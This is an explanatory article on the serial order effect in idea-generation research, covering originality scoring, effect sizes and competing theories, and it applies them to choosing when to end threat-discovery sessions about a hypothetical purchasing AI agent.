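# Serial order effects and when to stop an idea-generation session

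## What do idea-generation studies measure, and what is a threat-discovery session?

The serial order effect is the tendency for people's later ideas in an idea-generation session to be more original than their earlier ones. Psychologists have reported it since the 1950s, mostly from short laboratory tasks in which people list unusual uses for a household object. The effect matters when choosing a stop rule, the criterion for ending a session. New ideas also come more slowly as a session goes on, so whoever sets the rule has to weigh the slower pace against the chance that later ideas will be better.

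A poor stop rule usually does little harm, as when a marketing team stops too soon and gets a duller slogan. The consequences can be much worse in a threat-discovery session, a meeting or exercise held to list ways an AI system could lead to serious harm, because nobody may later look for a danger that the participants never wrote down. Most of the evidence on timing comes from laboratory tasks, though, and how well it applies to these sessions depends on what people do in those tasks and what researchers count.

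### The laboratory task

In a divergent thinking task, people are asked for many different answers to an open question. The best-known is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list uses for a common object. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *“Robust” but Tiny*, reanalysed a typical set of answers from 202 people in Germany, most of them university students. Each person had two and a half minutes per object to list uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. They were told to write down "as many uncommon and creative uses" as they could think of, so they had to aim for both quantity and quality.

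Other studies use different instructions and time limits. In *A snapshot of creativity*, Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009) gave students three minutes to list uses for a brick and three for a knife, and told them to be creative. In *It's not who you know*, a study of children, the experimenters handed each child a paperclip and asked for all the things it could do, without mentioning creativity or setting a time limit. Each child continued until no further uses came to mind. These choices affect the results because a person can spend two minutes on many ordinary answers or a few clever ones, and the instructions influence which they do.

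Researchers usually take three measures from a person's list. *Fluency* is the number of valid answers. *Flexibility* is the number of categories the answers fall into. In *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory* (2025), people listed uses for a lunch box. Someone who proposed a drum and a maraca filled with rice earned two points for fluency and one for flexibility, since both are musical instruments. *Originality* is how unusual the answers are. The serial order effect is based on this measure, which is also the hardest of the three to score.

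If a researcher adds up originality points, people with high fluency, meaning those who list more ideas, tend to score as highly original too. In *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation*, Barbot (2018) notes that the correlation between fluency and summed originality often exceeds 0.80, which leaves the originality score with very little to add. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging over a person's answers or by scoring each answer separately, which studies of idea order require anyway. Barbot also points out that a written list is an incomplete record of thought, because people drop some ideas before writing them down and spend part of the two or three minutes typing.

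Psychologists keep using the tasks because the scores are related to creative achievement outside the laboratory. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) cites several studies that found moderate to large correlations with creative achievement in the arts and sciences. Those studies compared people with one another, so they don't show whether a person's tenth answer is better than their first.

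### Scoring three answers for a paperclip

Suppose 200 people do the paperclip task, and their answers include a bookmark, a replacement for a staple, and a skewer for olives. Researchers have three main ways to decide how original each answer is. The numbers below are invented, but each follows the method in its column.

| Answer | Mean of three raters (1 to 5) | People who gave it | Rarity in the sample | Distance in meaning |
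|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bookmark | 1.3 | 60 of 200 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A replacement staple | 2.0 | 4 of 200 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| A skewer for olives | 3.7 | 1 of 200 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The first method relies on human judgement. In the study by Silvia and colleagues, three research assistants rated every answer from 1 ("not at all creative") to 5 ("very creative"), with the guidance that creative ideas are uncommon, remote and clever. The researchers first sorted the answers alphabetically, so that raters could not see who had written an answer or where it came in that person's list. This is important for studying the serial order effect, because a rater who expects late ideas to be better might rate them higher. The method is laborious (two objects and 226 students led to 9,672 ratings), but pooled ratings can be fairly dependable. Barbot and colleagues report an agreement of 0.84 among the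 three raters of the paperclip answers, where 1 is perfect.

Rarity needs no opinion about quality. If $m$ people out of a sample of $N$ gave an answer, its rarity is

$$1 - \frac{m}{N},$$

which gives the bookmark $1 - 60/200 = 0.70$. Some researchers use cruder versions. Uniqueness scoring awards one point to an answer that only one person gave and nothing to any other, so the skewer earns a point and the staple none. Threshold scoring works in steps. In the version that Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025), in *MUSERAG*, describe, an answer earns three points if at most 1% of people gave it, two points up to 3%, one point up to 10% and none beyond that. The skewer gets three points, the staple two and the bookmark none.

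To measure distance in meaning, a computer program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a very large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In Beaty and Johnson's example, "hammer" is closer to "nail" than to "tissue". An answer's score is one minus its similarity to the name of the object. Scoring takes seconds, needs no raters, and always gives the same answer the same score. A known flaw is that some ways of combining words give a longer, more detailed answer a lower distance score than a short one, whatever the idea behind it.

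The methods can score the same idea differently. Hardly anyone thinks of the staple, so it scores high on rarity. But staples and paperclips occur in the same kinds of text, so a program places them close together in meaning, and a rater may find the idea a little dull. A finding that late ideas are "more original" can therefore mean different things in different studies. The methods also differ in how consistently they rank people. When Barbot and colleagues compared each person's scores across the three objects, consistency was 0.80 for distance in meaning, 0.67 for raters and 0.45 for rarity, compared with 0.84 for fluency.

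### Why rarity depends on who else was asked

Silvia and colleagues argue that one weakness of rarity as a measure is that it depends on sample size. In a sample of 20 people, most answers will be unique because the pool is small. If 200 more people are added, many of those answers will stop being unique, although the ideas are the same.

Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of proposing the olive skewer, and one person in the sample has done so. The chance that nobody else has is $0.98^{N-1}$, which is about 0.68 with 20 people and about 0.01 with 220. The same idea will probably earn a uniqueness point in the small study and almost certainly not in the large one.

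Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, measured how much this matters in practice, using the German answers described above. The 202 people gave 1,401 answers for the paperclip, about seven each. Many of these were repeats, which left 262 different ideas, and 113 of the 262 came from one person only. Forthmann and colleagues treated the count for each idea as an estimate of how likely people in general are to think of it. They then calculated the reliability of those estimates, which is 0 if the differences between ideas are all sampling noise and 1 if the estimates are exact:

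$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the estimates}}{\text{variance of the estimates across ideas}}.$$

With all 202 people, the reliability of the estimates was 0.66. The researchers also drew smaller samples at random, 100 times for each size, and for the paperclip the average reliability was 0.59 with 150 people, 0.47 with 100 and 0.14 with 50. They extrapolated that a study would need 300 to 400 people to reach 0.80. Estimates were least reliable, at about 0.50, for ideas that only one person gave, which rarity scoring credits most. A rarity result from 30 or 40 students is therefore weak evidence about which ideas are rare.

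Someone also has to decide when two wordings express the same idea. Bangash and colleagues worked with 5,703 answers from 109 people, which two trained assistants had sorted into groups under the same written rules. One assistant made about 400 groups per task and the other about 231. Finer sorting makes more ideas look rare. The two assistants still ranked the participants in a similar order (a correlation of 0.77 for threshold scores), so how finely the answers are sorted affects comparisons between people less than it affects counts of how many different ideas exist.

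### Threat models and routes

A threat model describes how something could go badly wrong. It covers who or what acts, what they can do or have access to, which steps lead from there to the harm, and what might stop it. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write a threat model before deciding what to protect. A route is one distinct chain of steps within a threat model, from something an AI system can do, or does, to a harm.

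Routes matter because testing takes time and expert labour, and nobody can test an AI system for everything. A developer who worries that a model could help criminals break into a company's network divides that route into steps, works out which abilities the model would need at each step, and has specialists write tests for those abilities. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards. If nobody listed a route, there is usually no test for it, and good results on other tests give no reassurance about it unless it depends on an ability those tests cover. People who monitor a system in use may also notice a problem that nobody foresaw, though perhaps only after the damage has begun.

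In a hypothetical example, a kitchen appliance manufacturer buys parts through an AI agent, a program that can take actions in other software by itself. The agent reads stock levels, compares offers, places orders up to a fixed value without asking anyone, and pays the invoices. Eight employees from purchasing, finance and IT meet for an hour to work out how this agent could cause the firm serious loss, meaning more than the firm earns in a year.

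Two routes come up almost immediately. In one, a fraudster sends invoices that look like a regular supplier's but carry a different bank account number, and the agent pays them for months before anyone notices. In the other, the agent mistakes boxes of a hundred for single parts and fills a warehouse with motors that the firm cannot use or return.

A third route is harder to think of. The agent looks for the best price on every order, and over half a year it moves the firm's purchases of one small switch to five new suppliers. Each order is sensible and within the limit, but all five suppliers resell switches from the same factory. The factory closes after a fire, no other maker can deliver for three months, and the firm can't finish any appliances in that time.

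Each route needs its own test. For the forged invoices, an engineer can send the agent fakes in a trial environment and count how many it pays. For the quantities, an engineer can use a supplier catalogue with mixed units. Neither test would reveal anything about the switches, because no single order is wrong. A tester would have to simulate months of purchases and then trace who makes the parts, and no one does that for a route that is missing from the list.

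The laboratory terms apply fairly well to this meeting. Fluency is the number of routes on the whiteboard, and flexibility is the number of kinds of route, so forged invoices by email and forged invoices by post count as two routes of one kind. Ideas are also hard to tell apart here, since one participant may see a single route where a colleague sees two. Rarity scoring works poorly in a group this small. With eight people, an idea that only one of them has gets the highest possible score, $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$, and most ideas after the first few may well get it.

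Laboratory studies reward unusual answers, while a threat-discovery team needs routes that are unlisted, plausible and serious. An unlisted route need not be unusual. If the firm's existing list of risks omits forged invoices, adding them is the most useful thing the meeting can do, even if all eight people would have named them. Some of the studies give plausibility little weight. Beaty and Johnson report that their instructions to participants put novelty above usefulness. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people told to respond at random scored higher on distance in meaning than people told to be creative, so a nonsensical answer can outscore a good idea on that measure. None of the three scoring methods measures how much harm a route would do. If somebody in the meeting suggests that the agent might misread a project's code name and order four hundred garden gnomes, the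 idea would probably score well with raters, on rarity and on distance in meaning, but the mistake would cost the firm only a few thousand euros.

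## Are later ideas more original, and by how much?

Later ideas are more original on average, but the gain from one idea to the next is small, and its size depends on the task and on how researchers score the answers. Christensen, Guilford and Wilson first demonstrated the effect in *Relations of creative responses to working time and instructions* (1957). They gave adults several divergent thinking tasks, such as inventing titles for a plot or listing unusual uses for an object, with 12 to 16 minutes for each. Participants drew a line under their latest answer every two minutes, so the researchers could tell which interval each answer came from.

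Creativity rose as the minutes passed. Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, note that the rise appeared both in the plotted curves and in tests comparing the first half of a task with the second. Chen and Ding (2022), in *The Serial Position Effect in Divergent Thinking*, a review of the research since then, report that people produced ideas at a fairly steady pace in the 1957 tasks. Later researchers have usually found that the pace falls.

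### The people missing from the early curves

Few people give many answers, so the far end of any curve of originality against answer order depends on a handful of participants. Christensen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 6, 8 or 10 answers, depending on the task, so their curves describe only people with long lists. The curves understate the typical rise if people with short lists improve faster than others, and overstate it if they improve more slowly or not at all. Beaty and Silvia think the exclusions probably biased the findings, but the curves alone don't show in which direction.

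Ward ran into the same problem in a 1969 study of seven- and eight-year-olds. Most of the children had no answers left in the later time intervals, so he had to leave some of them out of many analyses. He also found that the more creative children were less likely to run out of answers, so his late intervals contained a different mix of children from his early ones.

For decades most researchers tested for the effect by cutting each list in two and comparing the halves. This method is crude because, in a list of 20 answers, it groups answer 10 with answer 1 but not with answer 11. Researchers also cut the lists in different places, some at the midpoint of the session and others at the midpoint of each person's list. Comparing halves can show that originality rises, but it reveals little about the shape of the rise or the gain per idea.

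More recent studies use multilevel models, which fit a line to each person's ideas and estimate the average line across people. In its simplest form the model is

$$y_{ij} = a_i + b_i\,j + e_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the originality of person $i$'s $j$-th idea, $a_i$ is that person's general level, $b_i$ is their gain per idea, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the line fails to capture. The lists can have any length, so researchers no longer need to drop people who wrote little.

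### The size of the gain

Barbot and colleagues applied models of this kind to the 4,752 German answers for the garbage bag, the paperclip and the rope, about eight per person for each object. They allowed for differences between the objects and for each person's fluency, gender and age, then estimated how much an idea's position in the list added.

| Measure of originality | Variance explained by position | *d* | Extra variance explained by a curve | Consistency of individual gains across objects |
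|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2.35% | 0.31 | 0.43% | 0.31 |
| Rarity | 3.53% | 0.38 | 1.67% | 0.25 |
| Distance in meaning | 0.10% | 0.06 | 0.03% | 0.00 |

The model accounts for other factors that affect originality, and the second column gives the share of the remaining differences associated with an idea's position in the list. At 100%, position would predict those differences exactly. For ratings, the share is about 2.5%.

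Researchers more often use *d* for the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If early and late ideas formed two groups 0.31 standard deviations apart, and the scores in each followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen late idea would outscore a randomly chosen early one about 59% of the time. The figure would be 61% for rarity and 52% for distance in meaning, where 50% means no difference.

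Originality ratings rose by about 0.04 points with each place in the list, or 1.6% of the average rating, which adds up to nearly 0.4 points from the first idea to the tenth. Each person's ratings also vary around their own trend line with a standard deviation of about 0.74, roughly twice that gain, so many people will have their best idea early and their worst one late.

A curved line fitted the data better than a straight one on all three measures, though the curvature explained only the small extra shares in the table. (The paper's discussion swaps the figures for ratings and rarity; those above come from its results.) For ratings and rarity, the gain slowed as the lists went on, and the fitted curve eventually turned down. The downturn is little evidence that people's last ideas are worse, because the fitted curve is a parabola, and any parabola that rises at a slowing rate eventually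 falls.

The effect was largest for rarity, and Barbot and colleagues suspect that the scoring method produces part of it. Obvious answers like the bookmark mostly come near the top of people's lists, so low scores are concentrated there. After that, almost every answer is rare, and the method barely separates an idea that two people in 200 had (0.99) from one that only one person had (0.995). Rarity scores therefore rise mainly because the obvious answers run out. The differences between the objects fit this account. The paperclip had several answers that more than 30% of people gave, and its slope was about twice as steep as the rope's, which had no dominant answer. The slopes for ratings and distance in meaning did not differ reliably between objects.

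In a threat-discovery session at the appliance manufacturer, forged invoices are the obvious idea, like the bookmark. Most groups would name them early, and a group that stopped there would have much the same list as everyone else. But once the obvious routes are on the whiteboard, the rarity result gives no reason to expect the fortieth route to be more unusual than the twentieth.

Distance in meaning hardly rose in later answers, and even with more than 4,500 answers the gain only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). Barbot and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since the classic explanation of the serial order effect is that people move towards ever more distant concepts.

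The last column of the table concerns individuals. People whose paperclip ideas improved steeply were no more likely than others to improve steeply on the rope. Individual improvement also correlated only weakly across the three scoring methods (0.14 to 0.23). With only about eight ideas per list, the estimate of each person's improvement is noisy, so these data could miss a stable tendency. For now, an organiser has no basis for using a warm-up exercise to identify people who improve late or to set individual stopping times.

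Another limit of the study is that Barbot and colleagues used data others had collected for a different purpose, and could not establish whether the raters knew where in the list each answer came. If they did, their expectations may have produced some of the rise in ratings. Expectations can't explain all of the effect, because rarity, which doesn't depend on raters, also rose, and because Beaty and Silvia found a clear rise in ratings after hiding the order from their raters. The short time limit is harder to dismiss, because in two and a half minutes nobody gets far into the part of a session that matters most for deciding when to stop.

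### People who give fewer ideas

Gonthier and Besançon (2024), in *It is not always better to have more ideas*, gave 595 people four divergent thinking tasks and scored each idea for originality and for elaboration, meaning how much detail it contained. Later ideas were more original, as usual, but people who produced fewer ideas tended to have more original and more elaborate ones than people who produced more, whatever the ideas' position in the list.

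The two findings are compatible because one concerns changes within a person's list and the other concerns differences between people. For example, Marta might write four ideas and Jonas ten.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | | | | | | |
| Jonas | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
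| Average | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Both improve by 0.1 with every idea, and Marta is ahead at every position they share. Her average is 2.65 and his is 1.95. Averaging over whoever is still writing is misleading, because the average in the bottom row drops at the fifth idea although nobody's ideas got worse. Excluding everyone with fewer than six answers, as Christensen and colleagues did for some tasks, would remove the false drop but also exclude Marta.

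The same point holds in general. Let each idea add $b$ to the originality of the next, and let a person's whole list start lower by $c$ for every idea it contains. The average originality of a list of $n$ ideas is then

$$a - cn + \frac{b(n+1)}{2},$$

which increases with $n$ only if $b/2$ is greater than $c$. For Marta and Jonas $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is about 0.17, so the longer list has the lower average despite its rise.

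This doesn't mean that Marta was right to stop, since a fifth idea would have scored about 2.9 on her own line. The comparison between people is more likely to reflect how they spend their time. Gonthier and Besançon stress that elaborating an original idea takes time and effort, so someone who writes quickly gets a longer list of less developed ideas than someone who works each one out. A group can lengthen its list by hurrying or by staying longer, and the finding is a reason to avoid hurrying. In a threat-discovery session, a hurried group fills the whiteboard with entries like "fraud" and "outage", which name a kind of harm but leave out the steps that would make them routes.

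How to score a list also depends on its purpose. Gonthier and Besançon recommend scoring people on their best two ideas or on their number of good ideas, instead of the average. If a good idea is one rated at least 2.0, Jonas has five and Marta has four, although her average is far higher. A team looking for dangers cares about how many serious routes it has found, and poor ideas on the list only take time to read.

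Studies disagree on whether originality rises more steeply for people who have many ideas. According to Barbot and colleagues, Gonthier and Besançon found that it does, though those people never caught up with the less fluent. In the German data the rise was weaker for people with many ideas, in both ratings and rarity. This may be because most of the gain comes in the first few positions, so a straight line through a short list looks steeper than one through a long list. Until this is settled, it is also unclear whether the 1957 curves overstate or understate the effect.

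### Children, arithmetic and other tasks

The effect also appears in young children. In *Serial Order Effect in Divergent Thinking in Five- to Six-Year-Olds*, Bai, Leseman and colleagues (2021) showed Dutch children pictures of six objects, including an umbrella and a toothbrush, and asked for as many different and unusual uses as they could think of. There was no strict time limit, and the experimenters kept asking what else the object could be used for. Later uses were rarer, as they had been when the same children did the task at age four. In their review, Chen and Ding also report the effect among older schoolchildren and adolescents, and in tasks about plot titles and impossible situations.

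Drawing may be an exception. Chen and Ding describe a 1977 study in which Phillips and Torrance gave children in fourth to sixth grade both verbal and figural (drawing) tasks. Late answers were more original only in the verbal tasks.

The evidence closest to a practical problem comes from arithmetic. Shaw, Yeghyayan and colleagues (2024, *Generating mathematical strategies shows evidence of a serial order effect*) gave 155 undergraduates eight minutes to find as many ways as possible to work out 820 − 410. The instructions did not mention creativity and only required students not to repeat a strategy. The researchers excluded responses that were not complete mathematical methods, such as looking the answer up online. Two raters then scored each strategy from 1, for a method that schools commonly teach, to 4, for a very unusual one, such as subtracting both numbers from 1,000 and taking the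 difference between the results.

The students gave 5.3 strategies on average. More than 90% managed three, and the odds of finding another fell by about 60% with each strategy. Creativity scores rose, levelled off and then rose again at the end. The evidence for the second rise is weak, because only eight students reached a ninth strategy and five reached a tenth, and Shaw and colleagues think a few individuals produced it. They describe the study as exploratory because they had not registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They do not mention hiding the order of the strategies from the raters.

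Even so, the result is useful here because every strategy in this study had to lead to the right number, whereas an answer to a brick task only has to be imaginable. A route in a threat model also has to work, with each step making the next one possible, so it is encouraging that originality still rose under this constraint. But 820 − 410 is an easy problem that every participant understood completely, and nobody understands an AI agent's possible failures that well.

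The serial order effect can apparently disappear when people are asked a different kind of question. Raz, Reiter-Palmon and Kenett (2023), in *The Role of Asking More Complex Questions in Creative Thinking*, asked people for creative and unusual questions about common objects instead of uses for them. Barbot and colleagues cite this work as a rare case of researchers discussing a null result for the effect. It is a single study, but people in a threat-discovery session also ask many questions ("what if the supplier's catalogue is wrong?"), and results from listing uses for a brick may not carry over to that part of the work. In meetings, people who have prepared alone may share their best ideas first, which would reverse the usual order.

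### From almost nothing to 14%

Barbot and colleagues also calculated the share of variance that serial order explained in earlier studies, where the published statistics allowed it. Most of the shares were small. Serial order explained about 5% of the variance in Beaty and Silvia's ten-minute brick task, 1.6% in a 2019 study by Kraus and colleagues that recorded brain activity, less than 2% in a 2017 study by Hass, and less than 1% in Gonthier and Besançon's study. In a 2019 study by Miroshnik and Shcherbakova, it explained 0.8% of the variance in expert ratings when the trend was fitted as a straight line and 2.2% when it was fitted as a curve.

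These shares are not measurements of one fixed quantity, because they depend on how far people get. If each idea adds $b$ to the expected score, the positions in the data have standard deviation $s$, and scores scatter around the line with standard deviation $\sigma$, then position explains roughly

$$\frac{b^2 s^2}{b^2 s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of the variance. When the share is small, doubling the spread of positions makes it about four times as large, even though the gain per idea is the same. Lists from a session of two and a half minutes cover a narrow range of positions, which may be one reason why the German figure for ratings is lower than Beaty and Silvia's. The gain per idea does not stay the same, however. It shrinks as lists get longer, so nobody can use the formula to work out the effect in a session of two hours.

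The largest figure comes from a 2025 study by de Chantal and colleagues, in which people saw different kinds of examples before or during three tasks. Barbot and colleagues estimate that the serial order effect there explained about 14% of the variance in distance in meaning, compared with 0.10% on the same kind of measure in their own data. They point out that de Chantal and colleagues told people to be creative, while the German instructions in their own study asked for both quantity and quality. The instructions alone probably don't explain the gap, because other researchers have found that telling people to be creative weakens the effect, and one direct comparison found that it made little difference. The examples may matter more, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

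Published figures may also overstate the typical effect, since researchers are less likely to report and discuss a null result. Nobody has yet combined the studies in a meta-analysis. Barbot and colleagues warn that doing so would be difficult because researchers define order differently and often omit the statistics needed to calculate effect sizes.

### What a small gain is worth

Barbot and colleagues leave room for two views of the effect. One is that it is a pattern in group averages with little practical importance. Position predicts very poorly whether a particular idea is good, the gain fades as the list grows, and it varies unpredictably from one object to the next. A team that paid less attention to its early ideas because "later is better" would throw away much of its best material.

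On the other view, a small effect can matter if it adds up or if the stakes are high. The arithmetic supports this when a team cares about exceptional ideas rather than the average one. Suppose a person's first idea has an expected rating of 2.5, and only ideas rated 3.5 or higher are worth following up. With the gain and scatter from the German data, and assuming a normal curve, about 9% of first ideas and about 20% of tenth ideas would be rated that high. Eight people who write ten ideas each would produce about 11 such ideas, compared with 7 if there were no gain, so a shift in the average that looks trivial can raise the number of exceptional ideas by about half. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, especially the normal curve, since raters usually give most ideas low marks.

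For threat discovery, the second view is more persuasive, but a higher originality rating does not mean that a harm is worse or more plausible. If the appliance manufacturer's employees come up with stranger routes to harm in the last quarter of their hour, some of those routes will be implausible or do little damage.

Even if later ideas were no better than early ones, a longer session would be worthwhile as long as participants kept finding new routes to serious harm at a reasonable pace. It would make sense to stop if quality fell, which hardly any of these studies found within the time they allowed, or if new routes came so slowly that the participants' time was better spent elsewhere.

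## Why would ideas become more original with time?

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people's strongest associations with an object come to mind first, so rare ideas arrive only after the common ones. The other is that people begin by recalling uses they already know and later switch to methods that produce better ideas. The difference matters when deciding how long a session should run. If the common ideas have to come out first, a group can't avoid waiting. But if people improve by changing their method, somebody could tell them the better method at the start.

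### From "chair" to something stranger

The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick set out the associative account in 1962. He pictured memory as a set of concepts joined by links of different strengths. When a person thinks of a table, activation spreads along the links to neighbouring concepts, and "chair" comes to mind almost at once. "Leg" and "food" have weaker links and usually take longer. Concepts that few people connect with a table come last, if at all. For Mednick, a creative idea combines concepts that lie far apart, so a person can form one only after activation has reached them. Later ideas should therefore be rarer, and they should come more slowly because they depend on weak links.

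Originality can rise even if nothing spreads through memory. Suppose three uses for an object have strengths of 60, 30 and 10, and a person picks each time among the uses not yet given, with odds proportional to strength. The weakest use comes first 10% of the time, second 19% of the time and third 71% of the time. The rare answer tends to come late because the person has already used up the others. In this example, originality depends on how many ideas the person has already given, and time matters only because giving them takes time.

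Mednick also thought that some people are more creative because their associations are more even in strength, while less creative people have a few very strong associations and little else. Creative people should then start more slowly, because they have no dominant answer to give first, but keep going for longer.

Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, tested this with 150 students. The students had one minute for each of six words, such as "street" and "lion", to write down every word that came to mind, with no instruction to be creative. The researchers scored each answer by its rarity in the sample, as with the paperclip, and compared the most creative third of the students with the least creative third, based on two Alternate Uses tasks and the students' descriptions of themselves.

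The students wrote 18 words a minute in the first half of each task and 12 in the second, while their answers became less common. Creative students and the others both slowed down and moved towards rarer words, with no reliable difference in the pattern. The strength of their associations was also much the same. For "street", 73% of all students wrote "car" and 21% wrote "sidewalk", and across the six words the ten most common answers were about as common among creative students as among the others. The creative students wrote faster, at 16 words a minute against 13, and once the researchers allowed for the number of words, most of the difference in rarity between the groups disappeared. Benedek and Neubauer conclude that creative people reach uncommon thoughts by the same path as others, but faster.

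These results support the part of Mednick's account that matters most here, because the words became rarer even though nobody was trying to be original. They don't support his theory of individual differences. They also come from one-minute lists of single words, and thinking of a word associated with "brick" is different from thinking of a use for a brick. Benedek and Neubauer suspect that creative people list words faster because they are better at suppressing the ones they have already written, and suppression is part of the other explanation.

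### What people say while they search

The other explanation is the executive account, which Beaty and Silvia proposed as a rival to Mednick's. Psychologists call a mental process executive if it steers attention and thought towards a goal. Beaty and Silvia argue that several such processes would make later ideas better. People replace a poor strategy with a better one. They also leave a category when they run out of ideas in it, so somebody who has listed a wall, a fireplace and a garden path stops listing things to build and looks for another kind of use. Meanwhile, they have to hold back the obvious answers, which keep coming to mind.

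Gilhooly, Fioratou and colleagues (2007) studied strategies directly in *Divergent thinking*. They asked 40 students to say their thoughts aloud while writing down uses for six objects, with two minutes for each. Another 64 students did the task in silence, to check whether talking changes the results. It apparently doesn't, since the two groups produced about the same number of uses (27 and 26 on average over the six objects) and judges rated the uses about equally novel. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,343 short phrases and identified four strategies.

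| Strategy | What the person does | Example | Average position of its first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recalls a use they already know | Stopping a car from rolling away with a brick, as the student's father once did | 2.59 |
| Disassembly | Takes the object apart and finds uses for the pieces | Tying up hair with a shoe's laces | 5.27 |
| Broad use | Goes through wide categories, such as transport | Floating goods down a river in a barrel | 5.35 |
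| Property | Starts from a feature of the object | Poking holes in paper with a pencil, because it is sharp | 6.06 |

The positions count all phrases, not just ideas, so they include remarks such as "what else could I use a shoe for?" Averaged over the six objects, memory came first for 39 of the 40 students. Students who took objects apart more often had more novel uses on average. Those who relied more on memory had more uses, and somewhat more novel ones, since a person can remember a use that few others have come across.

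The figure of 39 out of 40 depends on how the researchers classified the phrases. A third of all phrases named a use without explanation, and the researchers assumed these uses came from memory. Only 9% of the phrases mentioned a particular memory. Some of the unexplained early uses may have been invented rather than remembered.

Gilhooly and colleagues' second experiment reduces this worry. They gave 103 students two minutes to list uses for either a tyre or a barrel, then asked them to circle every use they had never seen or heard of before. Old uses for the tyre included a swing and a crash barrier, and new ones included a picture frame and waist protection. The old uses came at position 3.48 on average and the new ones at 5.81. An independent judge also rated a sample of the new uses as more novel than a sample of the old ones (4.80 against 3.37 on a seven-point scale).

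The students who produced many new uses were not the same as those who produced many old ones. Students who thought of more new uses tended to do better at listing words that begin with H, which takes a lot of deliberate control because people don't normally search their vocabulary by first letter. Those who thought of more old uses tended to do better at naming animals, which is more automatic. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if remembering and inventing were partly separate skills.

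### Intelligence and the brick

To look for executive control in a different way, Beaty and Silvia gave 133 students at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro ten minutes to type creative uses for a brick, while software recorded the time of each answer. The students typed 13.6 ideas on average, most of them in the first few minutes. Creativity ratings rose steeply and then flattened towards the end.

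The students then took six tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In one, they had to work out how a folded and punched sheet of paper would look unfolded. Beaty and Silvia reasoned that if activation simply spreads through memory, intelligence should not affect how much ideas improve over time. If people have to manage their search, those who are good at managing it should find creative ideas early and improve less.

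Students with higher scores did have more creative ideas, though not more ideas, and their creativity rose less over time. In Beaty and Silvia's model, the gain per minute was

$$0.112 - 0.042\,g,$$

where $g$ is a student's average score on the six tests, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A student with $g = -1$ gained 0.154 a minute and one with $g = 1$ gained 0.070. (These are units of the statistical model and not points on the rating scale.) Beaty and Silvia describe the effect as effectively absent at the highest levels of intelligence in their sample. Their equation implies something milder, because the gain reaches zero only at $g \approx 2.7$, and few if any of 133 students would score that far above the mean on six tests together. It is safer to conclude that the rise was much smaller for the strongest students.

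The associative account could still explain this if everyone thinks of the wall and the fireplace first, and intelligent people wait for something better before answering. Activation would still produce the ideas, and intelligence would only filter them. Intelligent students should then have taken longer to type a first answer, but Beaty and Silvia found almost no correlation between intelligence and time to the first idea (−0.037).

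This counts against a pure spreading account, but not decisively. With 133 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.21 and 0.13, so the study could have missed a small delay. Beaty and Silvia acknowledge that the test also assumes activation spreads equally fast in everyone. Benedek and Neubauer's creative students produced words faster than the others. If intelligent students are also faster, they could think of a wall, reject it and still type their first answer as early as everyone else.

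Beaty and Silvia measured intelligence but did not change it, so something correlated with intelligence might explain their result. They didn't observe anyone's strategies, and they say their evidence is indirect. They also used only one object. In the German data, a person's improvement on one object only weakly predicted their improvement on another, so claims that a certain kind of person improves less call for caution. Barbot and colleagues note that Hass's 2017 findings on intelligence match Beaty and Silvia's, while Runco in 1986 and Miroshnik and Shcherbakova in 2019 reported contradictory findings.

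Beaty and Silvia admit to having exaggerated their criticism of the associative explanation to sharpen the contrast, and they suspect that controlled and automatic processes work together. For example, some participants in Gilhooly and colleagues' study deliberately used association by repeating "brick, brick, brick" to themselves.

### Switching and holding back

If control matters, it should be possible to find out which kind. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates of serial order effect in verbal divergent thinking*, tested 35 students in Shanghai on three executive abilities. Shifting is the ability to change from one task to another, which the students showed by alternating between judging numbers and judging letters. Inhibition is the ability to hold back an automatic response, such as reading the word "red" aloud when the task is to name the colour of its letters. Updating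 is the ability to keep track of changing information.

The students also had three minutes for each of eight objects and were told to find uses that nobody else would think of. They answered aloud while the researchers recorded their brain activity. They gave about six uses per object, and the last two were more original than the first two (2.13 versus 1.94 on a five-point scale).

When the researchers split the students at the median on each ability, only shifting made a difference to the rise. Good shifters rose from 1.92 to 2.19, while poor shifters rose from 1.95 to 2.07, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to switch to new categories helps produce the effect.

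This fits awkwardly with the brick study. Beaty and Silvia found that students with better control improved less, because they started well. Wang and colleagues found that students with better control improved more, from the same starting point. Both teams count their result as support for the executive account, but an account that fits either result doesn't make a firm prediction. Both findings could be right, since fluid intelligence and shifting are different abilities and ten minutes gives a slow starter more time to catch up than three, but nobody has shown that they are.

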